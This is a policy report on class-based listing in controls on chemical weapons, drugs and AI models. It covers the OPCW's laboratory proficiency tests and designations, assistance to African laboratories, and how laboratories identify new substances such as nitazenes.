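# Unequal national capacity to decide whether an item is controlled

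## Class-based controls and the expertise needed to apply them

Governments use international agreements to control many dangerous or threatened things, including toxic chemicals, drugs, rare timber and, more recently, powerful AI models. Item-by-item listing controls only the items named on a list, while class-based listing controls every item that fits a general description, whether or not anyone has named it. Under class-based listing, someone in each country must decide whether a particular drum of liquid or bag of pills belongs to the class. This official finding is called a classification determination. Countries differ greatly in the laboratories and experts available for these decisions, so the same rule can have quite different effects in different countries.

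Several institutions and treaties are important throughout this report. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with 193 member states by the Stimson Center's count, and tests the laboratories it relies on. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) supports national drug-testing laboratories. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) regulates cross-border trade in listed animals and plants through permits that national authorities issue. Government AI institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test what AI models can do, which is relevant to laws that apply only to models above some threshold.

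### Why drafters choose classes

The first entry in the Convention's schedules (its lists of chemicals) covers a class of chemicals. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) explains that such an entry fixes the core of a molecule and lets the groups attached to it vary. Here the core is a phosphorus atom bonded to fluorine. One attached group must be one of four small ones, and the other may be any chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms. *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) puts the number of chemicals under this entry at over two million. They include the nerve agents sarin and soman, as well as molecules that no chemist has yet made.

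One example of item-by-item listing is the *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) of the Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union that harmonises export controls. The list gives the name and registry number of each of 91 precursors, the ingredients used to make chemical weapons agents.

A class-based control covers new variants without an amendment. One of the Convention's entries for precursors of V-series nerve agents leaves two positions open and allows any of four groups in each, which makes ten molecules. Costanzi and colleagues count 84 known chemicals in the class when they include salts and other forms. The Australia Group lists one of the ten molecules, in two forms. When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of a different chemical in the class, which can be used to make a V-series agent but which the Australia Group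 did not control. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to it after struggling to buy the listed precursor.

Controlling drugs by name takes time. EUDA, the European Union's drugs agency (the EMCDDA until 2024), assessed the risks of three new stimulants in May 2025. According to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs*, the EU measure naming them entered into force on 12 January 2026, and member states had until 12 July to change their own laws, about fourteen months after the assessment. A seller can use those months to switch to another molecule. EMCDDA's *Responding to new psychoactive substances* warned that control may stimulate the search for an uncontrolled replacement, possibly a more harmful one. Eurojust and EMCDDA (2016) reported that by 2015 the agency was monitoring about 560 new substances, more than double the number under the UN drug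 conventions.

A class covers only the substances that fit its description. The Novichok agent that attackers used in Salisbury in 2018 fell outside every class in the schedules, so the Convention's members had to add new entries in December 2019. The need for certainty in criminal law also limits the use of classes. Eurojust and EMCDDA note that, for this reason, legislators name drugs individually or, in some cases, define groups tightly by chemical structure. Ireland and the United Kingdom have used tight group definitions for years, according to EUDA's *Perspectives on drugs*, and other European countries have since moved towards groups. EMCDDA's *Legal Responses to New Psychoactive Substances in Europe* (2009) also describes a looser type of law that covers analogues of listed drugs. *Legal approaches to new psychoactive substances* (2023) concludes that the serious disadvantages of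 group-based drug laws outweigh their advantages.

The most relevant objection to class-based controls is that export control officers have little time and usually know little chemistry. Costanzi and colleagues give this as the reason the Australia Group lists chemicals individually. The Convention's schedules serve OPCW inspectors and officials, who can tell whether a chemical belongs to a family. Controlling a class saves drafters from having to amend the list, but it leaves more work for whoever applies the control.

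### The four steps of a determination

Deciding whether an item is controlled usually involves screening, then confirmatory analysis, comparison with the legal definition, and finally a written report. A state can do some of these steps well and others poorly.

**Screening** is a quick, inexpensive test that picks out items for closer study. Officers need test kits or handheld instruments, the training to use them, and legal authority to open a consignment and take a sample. Without screening, the laboratory receives either almost nothing or far more than it can handle. A controlled item that passes the screen is released without laboratory testing, however good the laboratory is.

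Another problem arises when officials treat the screening test as the final answer. In the United States, police use colour-changing chemical kits to test suspected drugs at the roadside. *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* (2023), a report based on a nationwide survey of police agencies, estimates that about 773,000 drug arrests a year involve these presumptive tests, and that around 30,000 of those arrests are of people who had no illegal substance. The data behind the second figure are poor, and the report calls the true error rate unknown. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *False Positive* cites documented false-positive rates of 15% to 38%. These rates are not comparable with the 30,000 out of 773,000 (about 4%), because an error rate among tests and a share of arrests have different denominators. The kits' manufacturers state on the packaging that a laboratory must confirm any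 result.

**Confirmatory analysis** is the laboratory work that establishes an item's identity well enough for a legal decision. For a chemical or a drug, the analyst typically separates the mixture, records a spectrum (a pattern characteristic of the molecule) and compares it with that of a reference standard, a pure, certified sample of a known substance. The state therefore needs the instruments, people to run and repair them, and a supply of reference standards. Shared resources help a little. SWGDRUG, a scientific working group that develops minimum standards for the analysis of seized drugs, offers searchable libraries of mass and infrared spectra and a calculator for working out what can be concluded about a whole seizure from tests on a few tablets.

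Class-based listing makes this step harder because a class can include substances that nobody has yet made and measured, and which are therefore missing from every spectral library. An analyst who encounters a new variant has no standard to compare it with and must work out its structure from the data, which takes better instruments and much more skill. The EMCDDA described testing products for unknown or unexpected substances as slow, complex and expensive. A laboratory that lacks the means may report no result, or report the nearest known substance in its library instead.

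A class can also make the laboratory's job easier, though. 2-MMC, one of the three stimulants that the EU named in 2026, has close relatives that differ only in where one small group sits on a ring. If a law names only 2-MMC, the laboratory must determine that position, but it can skip this step if the law covers the group in any position. Whether a class demands more expertise than a list of names depends on which substances it covers and how easily instruments can distinguish them from those it doesn't.

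**Matching the result to the legal definition** requires someone who understands both the science and the current legal text. Suppose the laboratory has correctly identified a liquid as the V-series precursor that Syria declared. The Convention's entry contains neither its usual name nor its registry number, so an officer who searches for either will find nothing and may release a controlled chemical. The OPCW guide includes advice from the organisation's scientific board not to rely on registry numbers alone to decide what the schedules cover. Item-by-item lists have a milder version of this problem, since one chemical can have many synonyms, and the Australia Group warns in a technical note that some forms of a listed chemical have their own registry numbers.

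Software can do part of this work. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022) helps national authorities and customs officers identify chemicals that the schedules cover. Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype that converts a name or registry number into a molecular structure and checks it within seconds against several control lists, including entries for chemical families. They acknowledge that the interface suits chemists, that the conversion engine fails on some names and numbers, and that each country would have to adapt the tool to its own law. The result also depends on what the officer enters. If a smuggler's shipping papers give a false name and the officer enters it, the software will classify the named chemical, not the one in the drum. Better matching tools therefore do not reduce the need for confirmatory analysis.

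A chemist's opinion becomes an enforceable decision when it is backed by a report that can withstand legal challenge. For this, the state needs a law that gives the laboratory's findings official standing, records of who held the sample at each moment, and an analyst able to defend the method in court. Accreditation, by which an outside body certifies that a laboratory works to a recognised standard, spares the analyst from proving the laboratory's competence in every case. Where these are missing, a correct identification can still be overturned on appeal, and foreign authorities have little reason to rely on it.

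Colorado law now distinguishes between a screening test and proof. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorimetric Field Drug Tests in Drug Possessions* (2026), an officer who has used a colour test and suspects a person only of a low-level possession offence must issue a summons instead of making an arrest. Police in the state had arrested about 300 people a year as a result of the tests, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado becomes first state to ban arrests solely based on field drug* (2026). Before accepting a guilty plea in such a case, a judge must also warn the defendant that the tests can give false positives and are inadmissible in court. The warning also says that the tests have "known error rates", a claim that the national estimate does not make.

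The same sequence applies to other goods, though the equipment differs. Confirmatory analysis may mean examining the wood cells in a plank under a microscope or estimating the computing power used to train an AI model.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a report that a controlled item is present when it is not, and a false negative is a report that none is present when one is. Either error can occur at any of the four steps, and an officer who misreads a definition does as much damage as a badly calibrated instrument.

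Uniform enforcement means treating the same item the same way at every border, so false positives undermine it as well as false negatives. People who worry about smuggling tend to look only at false negatives, because these let controlled items through. But a lawful trader whose solvent clears one port in a day and is held at another for a month faces two different rules in practice. False positives also use up a weak state's scarce laboratory time and give other states a reason to distrust its findings.

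An agency under pressure to catch more controlled items can lower its threshold for suspicion, but it will then stop more lawful items too. It needs better tests or more skilled staff to both miss fewer controlled items and stop fewer lawful ones.

Countries that share a common control list still apply it themselves. The Australia Group (2026) harmonises its participants' controls, but its chair's statement of June 2026 affirms that all of them keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement.

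### Two states with unequal laboratories

In an invented example, States A and B apply the same class-based rule. Each receives 1,000 consignments, 20 of which contain a member of the class. State A detects 95% of these 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. State B detects 40% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Members found | 19 | 8 |
| Members missed | 1 | 12 |
| Lawful consignments wrongly flagged | about 10 | 49 |
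| Share of flags that are correct | about 66% | about 14% |

The last row shows that a third of State A's flags are wrong, even though it wrongly flags only one lawful consignment in a hundred. This is because lawful consignments outnumber unlawful ones by 49 to 1. In State B six flags in seven are wrong, so importers there have good reason to doubt a flag.

Together the two states find 27 of 40 members, a joint detection rate of 67.5%. If traffickers send all 40 through State B, it finds 16, and the joint rate falls to 40%. The number that gets through rises from 13 to 24, although neither laboratory has become worse. State A's good laboratory now finds no members but still flags about ten lawful consignments. If only a fraction *s* of A's traffickers switch, the joint rate in per cent is 67.5 − 27.5*s*, which is about 54% when half of them switch.

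All this assumes, above all, that traffickers know which state is weaker. It also assumes that they can reroute at little cost and still reach their market from State B. State B's error rates must stay the same when twice as many members of the class arrive, though a real laboratory might make more errors under the load, or notice the pattern and look harder. Both states must also examine every consignment once, with no later check to correct a mistake.

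Syria's choice of precursor and the turnover of new drugs suggest that evaders adapt to the text of a list, which anyone can read. It is less certain that they adapt to the quality of a country's laboratories, which is harder to observe from outside. But a trafficker does not need to inspect the laboratories, because he can try several routes and keep the one where he loses least.

Where laboratory funding does the most good also depends on whether traffickers can tell the states apart. If they cannot, an extra five percentage points of detection in either state adds 2.5 points to the joint rate. If they can, and they all go through B, raising A's detection rate from 95% to 100% adds nothing, while raising B's from 40% to 70% lifts the joint rate to 70%.

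## Chemical weapons: the OPCW's designated laboratories and its help to new ones

The detection rates of States A and B were invented, but real test scores exist for chemical weapons. Twice a year the OPCW sends national laboratories samples whose contents they don't know, grades their reports and publishes the grades with the laboratories' names. A laboratory that does well several times in a row can become a designated laboratory, which the OPCW trusts to analyse samples from its own inspections. The OPCW also trains laboratories that want to be designated, so its records give some idea of what outside help can achieve.

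### How a laboratory earns designation

OPCW inspectors take samples at chemical plants, storage depots and the sites of alleged attacks. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation can send these samples to designated laboratories and does not disclose which ones worked on a case. Governments don't need a designated laboratory to test goods at their own borders. A country without one may still be able to identify a controlled chemical, but outsiders have little evidence of whether it can.

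A candidate laboratory first needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It also needs accreditation specifically for analysing chemical warfare agents and related compounds. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists both conditions.

Beginners usually take the Chemical Analysis Competency Test before they attempt a proficiency test. In its call for entrants to the 58th proficiency test, OPCW (2025) asked newcomers to contact it early because a more suitable introduction was available. A laboratory can also enter a proficiency test as a trial participant, in which case the OPCW counts the chemicals the laboratory identifies but does not rate it.

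A proficiency test imitates an investigation of a suspected release. One designated laboratory prepares the samples, and another helps the OPCW evaluate the reports. According to conference slides by Atas, each participant receives two sets of three items: a sample, a blank and a control. The sample contains "spiking chemicals", which the organisers add deliberately. The blank is the same soil or solvent with nothing added, so the analyst can see which chemicals were already present. The control contains known chemicals, which show whether the method is working.

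The chemicals can be hard to find. In Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States described one test in which all six reportable chemicals were at trace levels or very low concentrations, and some of the interfering substances had very similar properties. Time is also short. A scientist at the United Kingdom's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory says in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that her team has 15 days between opening the samples and reporting the result, and works weekends and long hours to meet the deadline.

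The OPCW then rates each report:

| Rating | What the laboratory did |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every spiking chemical, with sufficient data for each |
| B | Did so for all but one |
| C | Did so for more chemicals than it missed |
| D | Did so for fewer than half |
| F | Reported a false positive |
| F* | Submitted its report late |

To gain designation, a laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its three most recent ratings must be three A's or two A's and a B. This is demanding even for a good laboratory. If a laboratory has a probability *a* of an A and *b* of a B in each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of meeting the ratings requirement over three tests is *a*³ + 3*a*²*b*. With an 80% chance of an A and a 15% chance of a B, this comes to 0.512 + 0.288, or 80%. Such a laboratory would still fail 20% of the time, usually because of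 a single C or worse.

Designated laboratories must normally take a test at least once per calendar year. If a laboratory performs unsuccessfully, the OPCW may suspend it temporarily without removing its designated status, or may withdraw that status. Either way, the laboratory receives no more authentic samples, though it may do other work for the OPCW. Any participant that made an error must also explain the cause and the remedy in writing, or the OPCW will bar it from the next test.

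A new laboratory has to build its whole record by taking tests, but experienced laboratories have some ways to keep their status without taking one. The two that assist with a test receive an A once they submit their reports. Under guidelines from 2015, the OPCW can also award an A to a laboratory that did not participate, according to a footnote in its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024). France's laboratory took neither the 56th nor the 58th test but holds an A for both.

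The OPCW designates laboratories separately for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, which require more sensitive instruments. For this designation, a laboratory needs two A's, or an A and a B, in the last two biomedical tests.

### Why one false positive brings an F

A laboratory that identifies six of seven chemicals and misses the last receives a B. If it also reports one chemical that isn't there, it receives an F. The OPCW's notes give no reason for this rule, but the purpose of designation suggests one. A designated laboratory's report may become evidence that a government used chemical weapons. If the laboratory misses a chemical, a true allegation may go unproven, although another sample or laboratory might still prove it. If it reports a chemical that isn't there, it may help to accuse a state falsely of one of the gravest breaches of the Convention. The error would also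 give any state accused later a reason to dispute the evidence.

The rule also discourages guessing. If ratings depended only on how many spiking chemicals a laboratory found, it would do best to report every chemical that looked remotely plausible. The risk of an F outweighs what a laboratory could gain by reporting a doubtful identification.

Some unexpected chemicals do not count against a laboratory that reports them. Participants in the 57th test reported six "non-scoring" chemicals, according to OPCW (2025), and only one participant received an F for a false positive.

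The F is a poor measure of overall skill. In the 57th test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, reported one false positive and received an F. In the biomedical test of the same year, OPCW (2025) gave the same rating to a Moroccan police laboratory that identified none of the four chemicals and reported two false ones. The Algerian laboratory could still be very useful to its country's customs service, because there a false positive would delay a shipment until someone repeated the analysis. The rule makes more sense for an international accusation than for everyday border control.

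### Where the designated laboratories are

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 of its 193 member states. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. Brazil had the only one in Latin America, and Africa had none.

Four of the 29 laboratories on the list were under temporary suspension, so only 25 could receive samples. The four are almost certainly the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two, because no other laboratory on the list has a C or a D among its latest ratings. The list followed the 58th test, and its membership may have changed since, because OPCW (2025) scheduled the 59th for April 2026 and a meeting on the results for July.

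The network grew from 19 laboratories in May 2016 (OPCW, 2016) to 25 in August 2022 (OPCW, 2022). But the biomedical network reaches fewer countries. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories, one of them suspended, in 14 states. All 14 states also have a laboratory for environmental samples.

Counting only designated laboratories understates what states can do. Slovakia has none, yet its military laboratory earned an A in the 58th test. Thirty-five states have a designated laboratory, or entered or helped to run at least one of the 56th, 57th and 58th tests. The other 158 have no recent public score for environmental samples. Some may have competent chemists who never entered, and the tests are harder than much border work, since a customs laboratory will often have a whole drum of the suspect chemical rather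 than a trace of it in soil. But a trading partner has no published result that would give it reason to trust a determination from any of the 158.

### The 57th and 58th tests

The two most recent tests with published results looked like this:

| | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sample preparation | Finland | South Korea |
| Help with evaluation | United States | Spain |
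| Spiking chemicals | 7 (one of them counted twice) | 7 |
| Regular participants | 17 | 25 |
| A | 2 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| F or F* | 2 | 0 |
| Trial participants (unrated) | 0 | 5 |

The table leaves out the assisting laboratories, which received A's for their work. The figures for the 58th test come from OPCW (2026).

The share of regular participants with an A rose from 12% in the 57th test to 48% in the 58th, mostly because different laboratories took part. A designated laboratory can choose which of the year's tests to take, and many of the strongest chose the autumn one. Laboratories from China, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Sweden and the United Kingdom entered the 58th test but not the 57th. Of the 12 regular participants that earned an A in the 58th, 11 were already designated.

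A fairer comparison uses only the 11 laboratories that were regular participants in both tests. They averaged 4.0 chemicals out of seven in the 57th test and 5.3 in the 58th. Ten did better the second time, and the other, a Malaysian defence laboratory, scored one chemical each time. The laboratories may have learned something between the tests, or the second test may have been easier for them.

Some evidence suggests that the 58th test was easier. In the 57th test, at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time missed *N*-methyl-*N*-propylethanimidamide, an amidine (a small nitrogen compound) that resembles part of a Novichok agent. Of the 23 laboratories that reported on time in the 56th test, 16, including those of Belgium, Germany, South Korea and Spain, missed a similar amidine (OPCW, 2025). The 58th test contained no amidine.

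These misses show why controlling a whole class of chemicals is demanding for laboratories. The Novichok entries of 2019 largely cover families of chemicals, and the 2025 biomedical test used two well-known members, A-230 and A-232, and the acids that form when they break down. Almost every rated participant identified all four. Laboratories from South Korea, Spain and Romania that had missed the amidine in the 56th test were among them. The comparison isn't perfect, because blood and urine need different methods from soil, and small amidines may be hard to detect for other reasons. But it fits the idea that a laboratory can be ready for the well-known members of a class and still overlook a chemical related to the obscure ones.

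Laboratories in rich countries do not always do better in these tests than those in poorer ones. In the 58th test, laboratories in China, Iran and Pakistan earned A's. In the 57th, laboratories in Japan and Poland received C's and Italy's customs laboratory received a D. Denmark's laboratory received a D in the 56th. Specialisation probably matters more than national income. Most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research bodies, which can keep a team working on chemicals that a civilian laboratory may not see in an ordinary year.

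Money still matters, since none of the 24 states with a designated laboratory is among the world's poorest. Laboratories in the same country can also get very different results. Hungary's military medical centre earned an A in the 2025 biomedical test, while another Hungarian military laboratory had none of its identifications accepted in the 58th environmental test. An official with a suspicious sample therefore needs to know which of the country's laboratories to send it to.

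### Finding a chemical and proving it

The Hungarian laboratory reported all seven spiking chemicals in the 58th test, but the evaluators judged its data insufficient for every one and gave it a D. Tanzania's Government Chemist Laboratory Authority, a trial participant, reported six chemicals and also received credit for none.

The OPCW publishes separate figures for chemicals reported and chemicals scored, so readers can tell whether laboratories failed to report chemicals or reported them without sufficient data. A laboratory that doesn't report a chemical may have prepared the sample badly, used an instrument that isn't sensitive enough, or failed to recognise a spectrum. If a laboratory reports the right chemical without sufficient data, others can't check its answer. It may have left out the spectrum of a reference standard, or relied on one technique where it needed two that agree.

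In the 58th test, the 13 regular participants graded below an A lost 28 points in total, 23 for insufficient data and five for not reporting a chemical. The Hungarian laboratory lost seven of the 23, but insufficient data was still the main reason among the others. In the 57th test, by contrast, the laboratories that reported on time lost 37 points, 23 of them for chemicals they had not reported. So the main reason laboratories lose points depends partly on what the organisers put in the samples.

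A laboratory that finds chemicals but can't prove they are present may need help with something other than a new instrument. In the 56th test, a Turkish research centre reported six chemicals and received credit for one. A year later, in the 58th, it received credit for six of seven. Such fast improvement suggests better reports or procedures, though the published results don't show what the centre changed.

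### Courses, projects and twinning

The OPCW began offering proficiency-test courses in 2015. An early course, in May 2016, brought six chemists from Pakistan and Algeria to its laboratory in the Netherlands, where they practised sample preparation and analytical techniques. One participant said they had come with questions from the two tests their laboratory had already taken.

A larger project began in 2019 with money from the United Kingdom. Its goal was a designated laboratory in Africa, according to OPCW (2024), but by its fourth phase it was assisting six laboratories, some in Kenya and Nigeria and others in Brazil and Chile. Designated laboratories in Finland and Spain helped to run courses and practice tests, and experts visited the laboratories to evaluate them. OPCW (2023) reported that five of the six had since taken the competency test or a proficiency test and had improved, but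 it gave no scores to show by how much.

The OPCW also runs a twinning programme, in which a candidate laboratory and an experienced one exchange staff for training and mentoring. Since 2023 it has had better teaching facilities at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology (the ChemTech Centre) in the Netherlands. Six chemists from Kenya and Nigeria spent a week there in March 2024 training in analytical protocols, sample preparation and reporting. For 2026, the OPCW announced an online proficiency-test course, longer courses in laboratory skills in Finland, India, South Africa and Spain, and a course for chemists who support customs services.

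### Algeria's laboratory

Algeria came closest to giving Africa a lasting place in the network. Its candidate was the gendarmerie's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology. OPCW experts assessed the institute at its request in 2014 and drew up a plan (OPCW, 2024). The institute's scientists took courses and held fellowships at the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a designated laboratory in Helsinki.

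In 2021 the institute still received a D. It entered one test in 2022 on a trial basis, then earned a B in the next test and two A's in 2023. Those grades were just enough for designation, which the OPCW granted in July 2024, ten years after the first assessment.

In May 2023 Algeria had also signed agreements for a 41-month, EU-funded twinning project with a research institute of the German armed forces, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Algeria strengthens its cooperation with Germany under the banner of OPCW*. Twinning can't explain the whole rise, because the Algerian institute had already gone from a D to a B before Algeria signed. It may have helped with the A's that followed, but much of the improvement is due to the earlier courses and fellowships.

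The institute took its first test as a designated laboratory, the 56th, in late 2024. It identified seven of eight chemicals, missing only the amidine that most participants missed, and received a B. In the 57th test, in 2025, it identified six of seven, which would have earned another B, but it also reported 2-(*N*,*N*-diethylamino)ethanesulfonic acid. The evaluators classified this as a false positive, and the institute received its F. The chemical's structure matches an oxidised fragment of some V-series nerve agents, so such a mistake in a real investigation could wrongly suggest that a chemical weapon had been present.

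The institute did not take part in the 58th test, and it is the only laboratory on the August 2024 list that is missing from the March 2026 list. The OPCW's note gives no reason. The F is the most likely explanation, since laboratories with recent C's and D's remain on the list, presumably as the suspended ones. The biomedical rules support this explanation, because they provide for temporary suspension after a C, a D or an F "other than a false positive identification", which suggests that the OPCW treats a false positive more severely. But the institute could also have lost its place for another reason, such as a lapse in accreditation.

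A laboratory can recover from an F. Poland's laboratory received one in 2021, then earned an A, a B and another A by the end of 2023, and was on the list in August 2024. Algeria's institute would need three new good results in a row. The earliest run it could complete by taking tests covers the 59th, 60th and 61st, because it missed the 58th. The OPCW plans to discuss the results of the 61st in July 2027, so the F will probably have delayed the institute by about two years even if everything goes well from now on.

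If the twinning project with Germany began when the parties signed, it was due to last until about October 2026, so the institute lost its place while assistance was still under way. Cooperation with the OPCW has continued, and the OPCW invited African states to a course on sampling and analysis in Algiers in April 2026.

### Nigeria, South Africa, Morocco and Kenya

Several other African laboratories have entered recent tests. The first number in each cell is how many spiking chemicals the laboratory reported, and the second is how many it scored.

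| Laboratory | 56th test (8 chemicals) | 57th test (7) | 58th test (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | 7 / 7, B | 6 / 6, F | absent |
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | 6 / 1, D | 6 / 5, C | 7 / 6, B |
| South Africa, Protechnik | 6 / 5, C | withdrew before the start | 7 / 6, B |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | absent | 6 / 4, C | 7 / 5, C |
| Morocco, police | absent | absent | 7 / 7, trial |
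| Kenya, Government Chemist | absent | absent | 4 / 3, trial |
| Tanzania, Government Chemist | absent | absent | 6 / 0, trial |

Nigeria has the clearest upward record. Its laboratory reported six chemicals in both the 56th and 57th tests, but was credited with one in the 56th and five in the 57th, so it had learned to prove its findings. An easier test probably doesn't explain the gain, because seven of the ten laboratories with scores for both tests identified a smaller share of the chemicals in the 57th. Nigeria's rise to six in the 58th is weaker evidence, because almost every laboratory that took both the 57th and 58th tests improved. If Nigeria's laboratory earned A's in the 59th and 60th tests, those grades and its B would meet the grade requirement, and it could qualify in early 2027 if it also had the right accreditation.

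The OPCW uses South Africa's Protechnik to train chemists from other African states, even though it isn't a designated laboratory. Protechnik made six correct identifications in the 58th test, the same number as Nigeria's laboratory, but it has fewer recent results because it withdrew from the 57th.

Morocco has two laboratories in the programme. The gendarmerie's laboratory received a C in both the 57th and 58th tests. The police laboratory identified all seven chemicals in the 58th test, months after its two false positives in the biomedical test. It was a trial participant, so this result doesn't count towards designation. The two tests involve different kinds of sample and the biomedical one is harder, so the contrast is weak evidence of how reliable the laboratory will be.

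Kenya's laboratory received help from the same British-funded project as Nigeria's, but it got credit for only three chemicals in the 58th test. Its results need to improve much more than Nigeria's, although one test isn't enough to tell how much the laboratory has already improved.

### What the assistance achieved, and the cost of keeping up

The British-funded project set out to establish a designated laboratory in Africa. The continent gained one in July 2024, with help from several donors, but had none by March 2026, so the result lasted at most twenty months. Brazil's army laboratory, by contrast, became the first designated laboratory in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2021 and has kept its status, with an unbroken series of A's since 2022. The OPCW mentions this success alongside its assistance to the region, but does not say how much the assistance contributed.

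Pakistan is a useful comparison for Algeria because chemists from both countries attended the course in 2016. Pakistan's defence laboratory earned an A in every test it took from 2021 to 2025. A week of training can't account for that difference. More plausibly, the two laboratories differed in their own resources, such as experienced staff and a steady budget, but there isn't enough information in the public records to check this.

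Nobody can measure the effect of the assistance precisely, because the OPCW helps laboratories that ask for help, and these would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Romania's laboratory, which the project did not assist, went from a D to a C to a B over the same three tests as Nigeria's. Nigeria's jump from one scored chemical to five, about a year after its chemists studied reporting at the ChemTech Centre, is consistent with useful training but doesn't prove that the training helped.

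The cost of upkeep is hard to quantify, but the OPCW refers to sustained expertise, specialised infrastructure and long-term investment. In practice a laboratory must maintain its instruments and accreditation, free a trained team for a 15-day test every year, and replace people who leave. A few departures can matter a great deal where only a handful of chemists have ever prepared a report to the OPCW's standard. Donors usually fund projects with an end date, but a laboratory must keep taking the tests for as long as it wants to keep its designated status.

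Repeated testing also carries a risk that more funding can't entirely remove. If a laboratory has a 3% chance of a false positive in each test and takes one test a year, it has about a 26% chance of at least one F within ten years. A country with two designated laboratories can lose one and still have the other, but Africa had only the one in Algeria.

Designation may not be the best target for a government that wants to enforce chemical controls at its own borders. Nigeria's laboratory belongs to the food and drug regulator, and Kenya's and Tanzania's are government chemists' departments. Such civilian laboratories are more likely to handle ordinary seizures than a military institute that specialises in nerve agents. A laboratory that reliably identifies six chemicals out of seven and can prove each identification would be a large improvement for its country even if the OPCW never sends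 it a sample, but donors who count only designations would record it as a failure.

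## Drugs: UNODC's tests and assistance for national laboratories

Drug laboratories have to keep up with a market that changes much faster than the list of chemical weapons. UNODC counts new psychoactive substances (NPS), which are misused drugs that the UN drug conventions did not cover when they appeared. UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025) gave a total of 688 for that year, including 101 that 45 countries had reported for the first time. Later reports raised the total to 755 and the number of new substances to 118, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026). In August, UNODC (2026) published a preliminary count for 2025 and 2026 of 698 substances, 110 of them new.

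A new substance stays on a national drug market for less than two years on average, according to UNODC. If a laboratory needs a year to obtain a reference standard and check its method, it has less than a year left to use them. It also can't prepare for hundreds of substances at once, so it has to guess which ones will reach its country.

### Identifying an unfamiliar nitazene

Suppose British police seize a powder containing a nitazene that their laboratory has never seen. Nitazenes are a family of synthetic opioids, many of them highly potent. The UK added 14 of them to its drug law by name in March 2024, and since 15 January 2025 has also controlled the family through a general definition based on chemical structure.

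*The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2024* (2024) starts its definition from a core molecule in which a single carbon atom links a pair of fused rings to a third ring. A short chain ending in a nitrogen atom is attached to the fused rings. The order lists the changes a molecule can have and still belong to the class. For example, the third ring may carry a chain of up to five carbon atoms attached through oxygen. The fused rings may carry any of several listed groups, but only at two numbered positions. The molecule's mass can't exceed 500 atomic mass units. To apply this definition, an analyst has to find out which groups the molecule contains and where they are attached.

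A colour test can't confirm whether a sample contains a nitazene, because different drugs can produce the same colour, and a filler or a second drug may hide the nitazene's reaction. Test strips are more specific because their antibodies bind to molecules of a particular shape, but this also means they can miss a new drug. In May, UNODC (2026) warned that standard strips and routine urine screens were unlikely to detect cychlorphine, an opioid from a newer family called the orphines.

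The laboratory will probably use gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC-MS) next. The instrument separates the powder's ingredients, breaks each one into charged fragments and records their masses. Software then compares the pattern with a library of known spectra. If the library has no entry for this nitazene, a hurried analyst may accept the closest match. This mistake is easy to make with nitazenes because much of the signal usually comes from the nitrogen-containing chain, which many members of the family share. An experienced analyst may recognise the family from that signal but not know the rest of the structure.

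A high-resolution mass spectrometer measures a molecule's mass precisely enough for an analyst to calculate its formula, meaning how many atoms of each element it contains. But a laboratory that knows only the formula may not be able to tell whether the substance is controlled. Protonitazene, one of the two most common synthetic opioids in the 2024 samples that UNODC (2025) reviewed, is covered by the British definition of nitazenes. Ethylene etonitazene has the same formula, but the link between its rings is two carbons long instead of one. In October 2025 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the UK government's statutory adviser, reported that this difference puts it outside the definition and named a second such nitazene (ACMD, 2025).

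The difference matters to the defendant. According to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2024), supplying a Class A drug such as protonitazene carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A psychoactive substance outside the definition would probably fall under a different law, under which the maximum sentence for supply is seven years and simple possession is not an offence in most circumstances.

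Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can usually determine the structure. The analyst places the sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals that depend on each atom's neighbours. These signals show where the groups are attached. The method requires an expensive instrument, a skilled chemist and enough of the nitazene, separated from the rest of the powder. Once the chemist has the full structure, they can check it against the definition even if nobody sells a reference standard for the substance.

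A laboratory with GC-MS but no NMR needs a reference standard to compare with the powder. Without one, it can report only that the powder contains something consistent with a nitazene. UNODC encourages laboratories to share such partial findings because they can support a public health warning. But these findings would probably not satisfy a court that requires proof that the substance meets the definition.

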